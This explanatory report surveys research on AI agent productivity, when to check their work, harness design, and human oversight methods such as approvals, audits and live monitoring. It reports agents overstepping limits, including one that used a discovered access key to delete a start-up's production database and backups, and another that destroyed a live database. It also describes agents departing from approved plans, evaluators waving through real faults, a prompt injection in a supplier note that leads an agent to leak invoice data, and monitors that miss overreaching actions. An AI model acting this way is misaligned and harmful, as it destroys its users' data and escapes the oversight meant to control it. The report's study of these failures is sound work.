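For this reason, when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it tried to measure how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The results are still the workers' own estimates, and the developers in the first trial misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points.

The latest experiment is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from holding back tasks that suit AI. But nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't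 show how much time either model saves overall. The result was also unusually easy to check, because a script's speed can be timed.

### When is it worth checking?

The worked example treats review time and the detection rate as fixed, but a worker can usually catch more errors by checking for longer. Lijo calculates how long a worker should check a draft if finding an error takes κ minutes on average. An error costs R minutes to repair if the worker finds it and c minutes if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error, q, is above the threshold

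q† = κ/(c − R).

When the error rate q is above the threshold q†, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†). If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. The best checking time is then about 12 minutes per draft if one in ten contains an error, but less than a minute if one in a hundred does.

In both cases, 0.85% of finished work contains an error that review missed. A careful worker checks less when the model improves, which saves time but leaves the quality of the finished work the same. Quality improves only once the model is reliable enough for the worker to stop checking. This exact result depends on the assumed relationship between checking time and errors found, and Lijo shows that the rate of missed errors drifts under other assumptions about that relationship.

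The worker also has to know the model's error rate, and measuring it takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A company that produces hundreds of similar reports a month could do this, but one with four large projects a year could not.

An employee's reasons for checking may also differ from the employer's. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check the result. The worker weighs their own effort against their rewards for success and penalties for failure, which are usually smaller than the employer's gains and losses.

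In an illustration by Huang and colleagues, a person working by hand succeeds 75% of the time. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Suppose the task takes the worker 2 units of effort, and the worker can't spot the AI's errors at all. The worker then benefits from delegating if the AI succeeds more than 61% of the time, but the employer benefits only if it succeeds more than 73% of the time. If a new model raises the AI's success rate from 55% to 65%, the worker starts using it and the employer is worse off.

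Delegating a task to an AI can be worth more than doing it by hand if the worker is good at checking. With an AI that succeeds 65% of the time, the task is worth 6.9 units to the employer if the worker does it by hand and 4.9 if the worker delegates without checking. If the worker delegates and catches around 59% of the AI's errors, the task is worth about 8.6 units after subtracting the cost of checking. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI makes skill at checking more valuable than speed at doing the work.

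They also find that a very small difference in skill can make a worker switch abruptly between doing a task and delegating it. This follows from treating delegation as a choice about a whole task. In practice, people hand over the parts they trust an agent with and keep the rest, so real changes may be more gradual. The AI reviewers in Lijo's experiment did behave abruptly, checking either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews, but their instructions stated the price of each check and each error, which employees rarely know.

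Huang and colleagues' main model also assumes that workers know how often the AI succeeds. METR's first trial suggests that people can be badly wrong about whether AI helps them, which could lead to even more careless delegation than the model predicts. But a worker who has to maintain the code, or whose name is on the report, loses more from a failure than a one-off penalty, so the model is most convincing for jobs where workers hand work on and never hear about it again.

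### Who pays for the escaped error?

Companies, like employees, can have an incentive to use agents' work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so agents can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Companies that use this work unchecked then gain a competitive advantage, because they keep the savings while others bear part of the harm.

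The break-even formula shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent completes a 16-hour task half the time, briefing takes 0.05H, and review takes 0.25H. Reviewers catch 80% of failures, and each failure they miss causes damage equivalent to 5H. Suppose also that the company bears a fifth of that damage and its customers bear the rest.

| How the company does the task | Cost to the company | Cost to everyone |
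|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1.00H | 1.00H |
| Agent, with review | 0.80H | 1.20H |
| Agent, without review | 0.55H | 2.55H |

Skipping review saves the company the most, but it is the worst option when the effects on everyone are counted. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would do the task by hand.

Catalini and colleagues' argument depends on how much of the damage falls on other people. A company that uses an agent for its own sales forecast bears most of the losses from the agent's mistakes, while one that sends customers an agent's faulty tax advice may pay very little until somebody sues or a regulator steps in. They therefore recommend liability rules that make companies pay for the harm their agents do.

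Catalini and colleagues' other main assumption is that checking stays expensive because it takes human time. *GDPval*'s timings fit this, since an expert took far longer to review a draft than GPT-5 took to write it. But the timings come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the difference is growing. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that checking can become very cheap when a computer can do it. In Lijo's model, people also check less as agents become more reliable. Catalini and colleagues expect agents to take on longer and riskier work at the same time, which would keep up the need for human checking. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

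They also warn that automation could leave fewer people able to check the work. Junior accountants learn to recognise a suspicious ledger partly by preparing hundreds of ordinary ones. If agents prepare them all, a company may save time now but have worse reviewers in ten years, which would lower d in the formula. This seems plausible but is so far a prediction.

### The twelve-minute estimate

The break-even points of 11 and 28 hours apply to tasks that a person still reviews. An agent can take over far less work completely. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate how much of each of 18,796 job tasks an agent could do with the technology of October 2026. The task descriptions came from O*NET, an American database of occupations. A task counted as fully delegable if a person would need only to assign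 it and accept the result.

In an employment-weighted average across 146 countries, workers spent 35.2% of their time on tasks that were at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% on fully delegable ones. Tasks that take a person about 12 minutes were the most likely to be fully delegable. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that many shorter tasks are part of physical or face-to-face work, while longer ones tend to include a step that needs human judgment or approval.

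The twelve-minute figure comes entirely from models' answers. Nobody timed a person or ran an agent. Each model rated a task and estimated how long it takes in the same answer, so a model that treats a task as simple may give it both a short time and a high delegability rating, which would produce part of the pattern. The ratings also depend on the instructions given to the model. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% at least partly delegable with neutral instructions and 56.8% when the instructions described it as a coding agent.

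People rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers, and their ratings broadly agreed with the models'. They disagreed mainly about whether a person would still have to check work that the agent could do from start to finish. The human raters considered 50 tasks fully delegable, but the models' combined rating put 42 of those at partly delegable. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño attribute that difference almost entirely to the disagreement about checking.

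## Which engineering changes make agents dependable?

Companies that use agents for real work mostly limit what the agents can do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agent systems and a survey of the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Among the surveyed systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers fixed the sequence of tasks beforehand instead of letting the agent plan its own.

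One of the 20 systems helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and finally identifies risks. The agent works out how to do each step, but it can't skip one or take on a different goal. A model acting as a judge gives each answer a confidence score. Experts check the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The team has no quick way to tell whether an answer was right, and learns of mistakes through delayed approvals and financial losses.

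Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, when agents were considerably weaker. They found many participants through their professional networks, and their sample includes few failed projects because they set out to study successful systems. If failed projects used fixed workflows just as often, the workflows wouldn't explain the successes. The study is good evidence of what working deployments looked like in 2025, but weaker evidence of why they worked.

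In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) read the ten-step limit as a sign of what agents couldn't yet do. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested in December 2025, failed about 40% of their 150 simulated customer-support tasks. If they are right, companies should loosen the limit as models improve. Pan and colleagues think companies may keep frequent human involvement as a deliberate design choice. Either way, a team that wants longer runs needs other ways to prevent and catch mistakes before the work reaches a person.

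### Deciding what counts as finished

One remedy is to agree on the acceptance tests before the work starts. An engineer at Anthropic built this into a harness for making whole applications. A planning agent expands a request of a few sentences into a product specification. Before each stage, the coding agent proposes what it will build and how to test it, and a separate evaluating agent reviews the proposal. The two revise it until they agree, and only then does coding start. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would, and sends the stage back if it falls short. For the level editor in an application for making video games, the agreed list had 27 criteria.

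The engineer gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full harness, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. In the single agent's game, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness also cost more than 20 times as much to run. The test used only one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The two set-ups differed in several ways besides the agreed criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how much the criteria contributed.

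In this harness, two AI agents agree on the criteria, and they could agree on the wrong ones. A company would want the person receiving the work to approve the criteria. For the invoices, the finance director would have to settle the questions that made the request open-ended. Writing the tests moves those decisions to the start of the job, when changing course takes little work, but the tests won't cover anything the director forgets to mention.

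### Splitting a long job into checked pieces

Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a 32-hour job 25% of the time. Suppose a company splits the job into eight pieces of four hours each. The agent completes each piece with probability

p = 2^(−4/16) ≈ 0.84.

The chance that all eight succeed is 0.84^8, which is 25% again. Splitting alone does not help here, because the same amount of work carries the same risk of failure.

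The gain comes from checking each piece before the next one starts. Suppose the check catches 90% of failed pieces, never rejects a good one, and allows one retry. A piece comes out right if the first attempt succeeds, or if it fails, the check notices and the second attempt succeeds. The probability is

p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × p ≈ 0.961.

All eight pieces are correct in about 73% of jobs (0.961^8). In about 15%, a piece fails the check twice, so the agent stops and a person can take over. The remaining 12% look finished but contain a fault.

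The table compares this with other arrangements.

| How the agent does the 32-hour job | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One piece, no check | 25% |
| One piece, a check at the end and one retry | 42% |
| Eight pieces, no checks | 25% |
| Eight pieces, each with a check and one retry | 73% |
| Eight checked pieces, but a retry is half as likely to succeed as a first attempt | 43% |
| Eight checked pieces, but each hand-over has a 3% chance of a fault | 59% |

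The 73% success rate depends on a retry having an independent 84% chance of success. But an agent that failed because it misread its instructions may misread them again. GPT-5 failed every run of about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, and retrying tasks like those wastes money. If retries never worked, the success rate would fall back to 25%. A checker that runs on the same model as the agent may also misread the instructions in the same way and approve the result.

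Pieces can also pass their own checks and still not fit together. For example, one piece may record invoice amounts with tax while the next treats them as amounts before tax. Testing the assembled job would catch some of these faults. Engineers also try to divide a job so that few details have to pass from one piece to the next, which is easier for a website than for a pricing strategy.

The example's results also depend on the shape of the success curve. With Hamilton's falling hazard rate (k = 0.6), the agent completes only 74% of four-hour tasks. If the pieces behave like separate tasks of that length, the job succeeds 35% of the time undivided and 48% of the time when split into eight checked pieces. Splitting it without checks would lower the success rate from 35% to 9%.

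### Keeping track of the work

An agent working on a task with many parts needs a record of which ones are finished. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a developer conference organiser, Anthropic staff described one such record. An agent first turns a request, such as one to build a copy of the messaging program Slack, into a list of features, each with a flag for whether it passes its tests. It also sets up a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which keeps past versions of the code. Another agent can then read these files and continue the work.

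When an agent's context window fills up, the harness can either summarise the earlier work for the same agent or start a new agent with an empty context and a handover note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as its context filled, and an engineer at Anthropic found that summaries weren't enough to fix this. Starting a new agent did fix it, but this approach works only if the note contains everything the next agent needs.

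*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines fresh starts with written criteria and checks. In each round, a managing agent reads the task record and sets one subtask with acceptance criteria and limits. A second agent carries it out in a fresh context. An auditing agent then inspects the resulting files and programs, without permission to change them, and reports what has been done. The manager marks something complete only if the auditor found evidence for it, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

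On one task, an agent in an ordinary harness kept trying an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. In the new harness, the failed attempt and the evidence still missing were recorded, and the agent collected that evidence in later rounds.

| Benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary set-up | Tasks completed, new harness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
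| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

WeaveBench tasks mix on-screen work with typed commands, while OSWorld 2.0 tasks are long desktop jobs. The WeaveBench result is the most convincing because both set-ups used the same model and the same underlying harness, Claude Code. On OSWorld 2.0, the two set-ups gave the agent different ways to act, which may account for some of the gain. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, also improved on OSWorld 2.0, from 7 to 12 of the 34 tasks Ma and colleagues tried with it. The harness helped little, and sometimes hurt, on short analytical tasks, where an auditor can report a wrong calculation but the agent must still be able to do it correctly.

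These results come from changing several things at once. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead varied one part of a harness at a time, in 176 combinations of settings. When the model had a context window of 32,000 tokens, clearing out or summarising old material raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 35.7 percentage points. Without this step, 79% of runs ran out of space. With a window of 128,000 tokens, the gain was only 2.7 points. Fan and colleagues also gave agents a tool for recovering text that the harness had cleared away, but the agents hardly ever used it.

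An explicit plan that the agent updated as it worked raised the smallest of the four models' score on the same benchmark by 11.6 percentage points. The two strongest models did very slightly worse with a plan, but their costs fell by about 30%, mainly because they did less redundant checking after making a change. None of the four models is among today's leaders, so the exact numbers won't apply to current ones, but a company can't assume that a component that helps one model will help another.

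Parts of a harness can also become obsolete. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the fresh starts Sonnet 4.5 needed had become "dead weight" with Claude Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer who built the game maker also stopped dividing the work into stages. The engineer kept the evaluator because it still caught missing features on the hardest builds, but it had become an unnecessary expense on easier ones. Teams therefore need to retest their harness when they change models, and to try removing parts as well as adding them.

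### Agents that check other agents

A separate evaluator doesn't automatically judge more strictly than the agent that did the work. In early runs at Anthropic, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work anyway. An engineer there spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions, which was still far easier than getting the coding agent to criticise its own work.

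Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, designed a system that gives the verifier more to work with. It uses one model throughout and proceeds as follows:

1. The model attempts the task ten times.
2. One verifying agent finds points on which the ten outputs disagree, such as a company's revenue, and consults the source files to settle them.
3. Another looks for evidence against the points on which all ten agree, and for requirements that all ten missed.
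4. The model reads both sets of findings in a fresh context, chooses the best output and corrects it.

None of these agents sees a reference answer or the grading criteria. The third step is necessary because agreement between runs was poor evidence that a value was right. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the office tasks in APEX-Agents, 34% of the values on which all ten runs agreed were wrong. A vote among the runs can't correct a mistake that they all make. Where the runs disagreed, at least one had the right value 74% of the time, but the most common value was right only 47% of the time.

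On five benchmarks of office and coding work, the system raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Opus 4.8. Majority voting added less than a point with either model. Always choosing the best of the ten outputs would have raised the average to about 63 without any corrections. The verifier's choices, before corrections, achieved less than a third of that improvement.

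The agent that challenged points the original runs agreed on never overturned a correct one, at least on APEX-Agents, but it missed many errors the runs shared. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake was in a later step. It tended to stop checking where the original runs had stopped.

Choosing an output cost $1.44 per task with Flash and $3.92 with Opus 4.8, and correcting it cost about three times as much as choosing. Generating the ten attempts is an additional cost. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $40 for every ten. This could be good value for a report that would take a lawyer two hours, and the delay is often acceptable, since 66% of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues could take minutes or longer to respond. But ten attempts at a job that changes files or records require ten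 separate copies of them, and some actions, such as paying a supplier, can't be repeated to compare the results.

### Rehearsals before release

A company can test how an agent handles the company's own cases by using finished work. For example, it can collect old support tickets, restore the information available when each one arrived, and hide how staff resolved it. AlphaEval took about a month per company to build its tasks, but a company that already has the records and knows its own rules may need less time.

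Only five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built such a test. Four assembled it from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the fifth had experts label cases from scratch. The other 15 relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions by giving them to different users. Teams in several industries started with a small set of questions with trusted answers, then added cases from real use after experts had reviewed them.

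These tests are especially useful when the model changes. A newer model can break an agent whose instructions were tuned to the old one, and one team had to keep old models running alongside their replacements. Without a test, its customers might have been the first to notice the problem. However, tests built from past cases can reproduce the mistakes staff made in them. If staff approved a $45,000 invoice because the procedure was out of date, a test based on that decision would wrongly penalize an agent for sending the invoice to procurement.

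Failures on past work can also improve the checks. Zhang and colleagues had Opus 4.8 study its verifier's failures on about three quarters of the tasks in one experiment and write new checking instructions. One instruction was to confirm that a growth rate covers the years in its label. On the remaining APEX-Agents tasks, the verifier scored 11 points higher with the new instructions than without any such instructions, and it also beat a version with instructions written by people. A company could do the same with its own rejected work, but it would need to set some cases aside to test whether the new instructions help beyond the cases that inspired them.

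In the next test, the agent receives the same live cases as the staff but only records what it would have done, and the company compares the two sets of decisions. As with checking drafts, it takes hundreds of cases without a serious error to show that such errors are rare. Someone has to examine the disagreements, because sometimes the employee was wrong. The trial also can't show how customers would have reacted to the agent's decisions.

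After that, a company can release the agent where its mistakes do the least harm. Just over half of the surveyed systems mainly serve the company's own employees. Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that they started there because employees can spot an error before it reaches a customer. Other teams let the agent suggest actions and had engineers carry them out. These precautions seem sensible, but the study has no comparison group of companies that skipped them, so it can't show how many failures they prevented.

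### The PocketOS deletion

Rehearsals won't expose every rare failure, so a company also has to limit the damage an agent can do. In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of a start-up called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent, running on a Claude Opus model in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code it was scanning. It used the key to delete the production database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody watching could have intervened in that time, so the protection had to be in place beforehand.

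A *sandbox* is a closed environment where an agent can run programs and change files without affecting anything outside. It offers little protection if it contains a key to an outside service. Anthropic therefore keeps keys out of the sandbox in its service for long-running agents. When an agent needs an outside service, it sends the request to an intermediary program. That program fetches the key from a secure store and makes the call, so the agent never receives the key. This also protects against attackers who hide instructions in a document to trick the agent into revealing it. At PocketOS, however, the key was in the code itself, so somebody would also have had to find and remove it.

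The intermediary will still carry out a harmful request if the key allows it. An agent that repairs code rarely needs permission to delete a database, and a key without that permission would have prevented the nine-second deletion. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave their agents read-only access. Another built a layer of restricted commands between the agent and the company's live tools. One team gave each agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that agents could get around the limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

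Retries can do damage even when an agent has the right permissions. Red Hat, which sells infrastructure for agents, gives the example of a support agent that sends a ticketing system a request to create a ticket. The system creates it, but the reply doesn't arrive in time, so the agent's software treats the request as failed and sends it again. By 6 a.m. there are 43 tickets for the same problem, and each has triggered an automatic email. The standard solution is to give every request a unique number and reuse that number for any retry. If the ticketing system receives the same number again, it returns the original result instead of creating another ticket. Engineers call such a request *idempotent*.

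The same precaution matters after a crash. Anthropic stores a log of each agent's actions outside the harness, so a new copy of the harness can read it and resume from the last entry. But if the harness crashes after making a payment and before logging it, the new copy will pay the supplier again unless the bank recognises the repeated request.

*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier state. It could have saved PocketOS's data if the backups had been somewhere the key couldn't reach. Backups may also fail to restore everything. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. A company can check for this problem by practising a full restoration before it gives an agent write access. Rollback can't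 undo a sent email or a payment, so those actions may need a person's approval first.

### What a tightly bounded agent gives up

These changes take money and staff time, but the bigger drawback may be that the agent can do less. Pan and colleagues conclude that companies deliberately give up capability to gain control. An agent with a fixed sequence of steps and read-only access could match the finance director's invoices against orders all day, but it couldn't do what the director asked for, which was to find out why so many invoices get stuck and change the process.

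If developers set every step in advance, a company may wonder why it needs an agent instead of ordinary software. One reason is that some steps require judgment. In the insurance system, for example, reviewing whether a treatment is medically necessary takes more judgment than looking up a record. Among survey respondents who had compared their agent with other software or human work, 83% preferred the agent, though this is less impressive given that all of them had already put an agent into production or a pilot.

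In one of the 20 case studies, developers let the agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox, and its changes had to pass rigorous automatic tests before they could reach the live system. The team could allow this freedom because mistakes in the sandbox did little harm and software is unusually easy to test. The finance director has no such test for a good invoice process, but the company could let an agent design a process and try it on a copy of last year's invoices, where an overpayment costs nothing.

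## How can people oversee agents without checking everything?

An agent can redesign the invoice process on a copy of last year's data without doing harm, but eventually it has to work on the real ledger, and the company must then decide when a person steps in. In 2025, most agents ran from start to finish and people inspected only the result, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). The table compares five alternatives, which a company can combine.

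| Arrangement | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Harm that is obvious from the request | Up to hundreds of interruptions a day | Harm that builds up over several ordinary-looking steps, and whatever a tired reviewer clicks through |
| Approve at milestones | A wrong goal or plan, before much work depends on it | A few longer reviews, with the agent idle meanwhile | Mistakes between milestones |
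| Approve above a risk threshold | Payments, deletions and other recognisably risky actions | Work to set the threshold, then few interruptions | Actions wrongly rated as safe, and quiet errors in routine work |
| Audit a random sample of finished work | Faults that recur often | Review time for the sample only | Most individual faults, and damage already done |
| Watch live, with the power to stop | Visible departures from the task | A person's attention for the whole run | Very fast actions, and errors that look normal on screen |

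### Approving every action

Requiring an agent to ask before each action should prevent it from acting without a person's consent, but the request may leave out information that person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, and it then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

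People also stop reading approval requests when they get many and nearly all are harmless. This loss of attention is called *approval fatigue*. Reviewers in any job tend to miss rare faults, and these requests also interrupt other work and often show only a raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 incident reports and finds that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script.

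Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. The same article reports better evidence from a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers, in which Anthropic replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

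The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approval requests with an automatic check. But even if real engineers refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always check its actions as closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew about security incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so awareness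 alone seems to do little to prevent it.

Some tools offer to stop asking about an action once the user has approved it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and deadline pressure instead of trust. If so, these tools could stop asking about actions that users approved only because they were tired or rushed.

### Approving milestones

Many experienced users would prefer to make fewer, larger decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, while two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. People also seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, but they are at least reading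 the plans.

Plan approval relies on the agent following the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers often check the plan instead of the code, treating it as a faithful account of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans with logs of what coding agents did. In the 2,646 sessions with both, agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so the departures were often harmless, but a person who approved the plan had not approved them.

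A milestone review is therefore more useful if the person looks at the work itself. For the invoice process, the finance director could first approve the agent's explanation of why invoices get stuck, then the proposed rules, then the results on last year's invoices, and finally the switch to live payments. An error in the explanation would be much easier to correct at the first review than at the last.

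### Approving only the risky actions

A risk threshold lets an agent take routine actions on its own, so people only have to check the riskier ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this in Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

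Fixed categories don't suit coding agents well, because the same command can be harmless in one folder and disastrous in another. Anthropic's auto mode instead uses a second model to judge each action that simpler rules don't settle. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans in August 2026. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the trial with 1,053 testers. Cursor, which makes a code editor with agents, says only about 7% of chats in its similar mode lead to an interruption.

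The dangerous commands in that trial were obvious, so 89% may be too optimistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The automatic check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

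How well a threshold works also depends on how people handle the requests that reach them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

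| Who decides | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model, which refers risky actions to the person | 10.0 | 54% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The model in the second group caught everything it was supposed to, but people then approved 46% of the excessive actions. Having fewer requests to answer did not make them stricter. In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw.

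Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as excessive only because nobody had asked for it. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the third group, so people weren't assigned to groups fully at random. But if a company knows it will never allow an action, it should forbid it in advance, because "never" was the only choice that reliably stopped actions.

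### Auditing a sample

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs a month and 2% of them, or 20, are faulty. An auditor picks 50 at random and notices every fault in them. The chance that all 50 are sound is about 0.98^50, or 36%, so the auditor finds at least one fault about 64% of the time. On average, the auditor finds one of the 20 faulty outputs, and the other 19 stay in use.

An audit that finds no faults is only weak evidence that faults are rare. If the auditor finds nothing wrong in 50 outputs, the true fault rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence), or nearly 60 faulty outputs a month. If the rate is 2%, the auditor would have to check about 150 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. At that same rate, an auditor who overlooks a fifth of the faults has about a 55% chance of finding any in a sample of 50, down from 64% for one who misses none.

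Audits work better for monitoring a process over time. If the auditor checks 50 outputs every month and the fault rate stays at 2%, the chance of finding at least one fault within four months is 98%. If a new model raises it to 10%, a single audit will almost certainly find several faults. The company can then look for the cause and recheck similar outputs.

Rare disasters call for more than checking a random sample of finished work. If one of 1,000 outputs is catastrophic, a random sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including it, and by the time an auditor finds it, the payment has gone out or the customer has the advice. Auditors can improve the odds by sampling more heavily where a fault would do the most harm, but they need to keep part of the sample random to catch faults in work that everyone assumed was safe.

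### Watching live

Live monitoring lets a person stop an agent before a mistake spreads. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested it on websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They did this mostly by being cautious, often ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. But supervision also narrowed their attention. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

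Watching an agent takes as long as the run itself. This can be worthwhile, since an agent might finish in 20 minutes what would take a person two hours, but it makes little sense for a run that lasts all night. Watching also can't prevent harm that happens faster than a person can react, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent acts irreversibly before asking. A stop button only prevents the next action, so a supervisor also needs to be able to withdraw the agent's access and restore the earlier state.

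### How oversight changes with experience

People give agents more freedom as they get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), based on millions of interactions, found that new users of Claude Code turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

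The longest one in a thousand turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it.

Anthropic interprets the interruptions as experienced users moving from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent. This is plausible, but the data don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments or how many errors they miss. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The agent also stopped by itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but this helps only when the agent detects its own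 uncertainty.

People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. In data from companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A model classified the actions, without access to any review outside the agent.

By the summer, many people had stopped approving each action individually. Anthropic's August article reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode has since become the default, so figures like these are now a weaker measure of what users choose. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual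 approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Does AI help reviewers find more faults?

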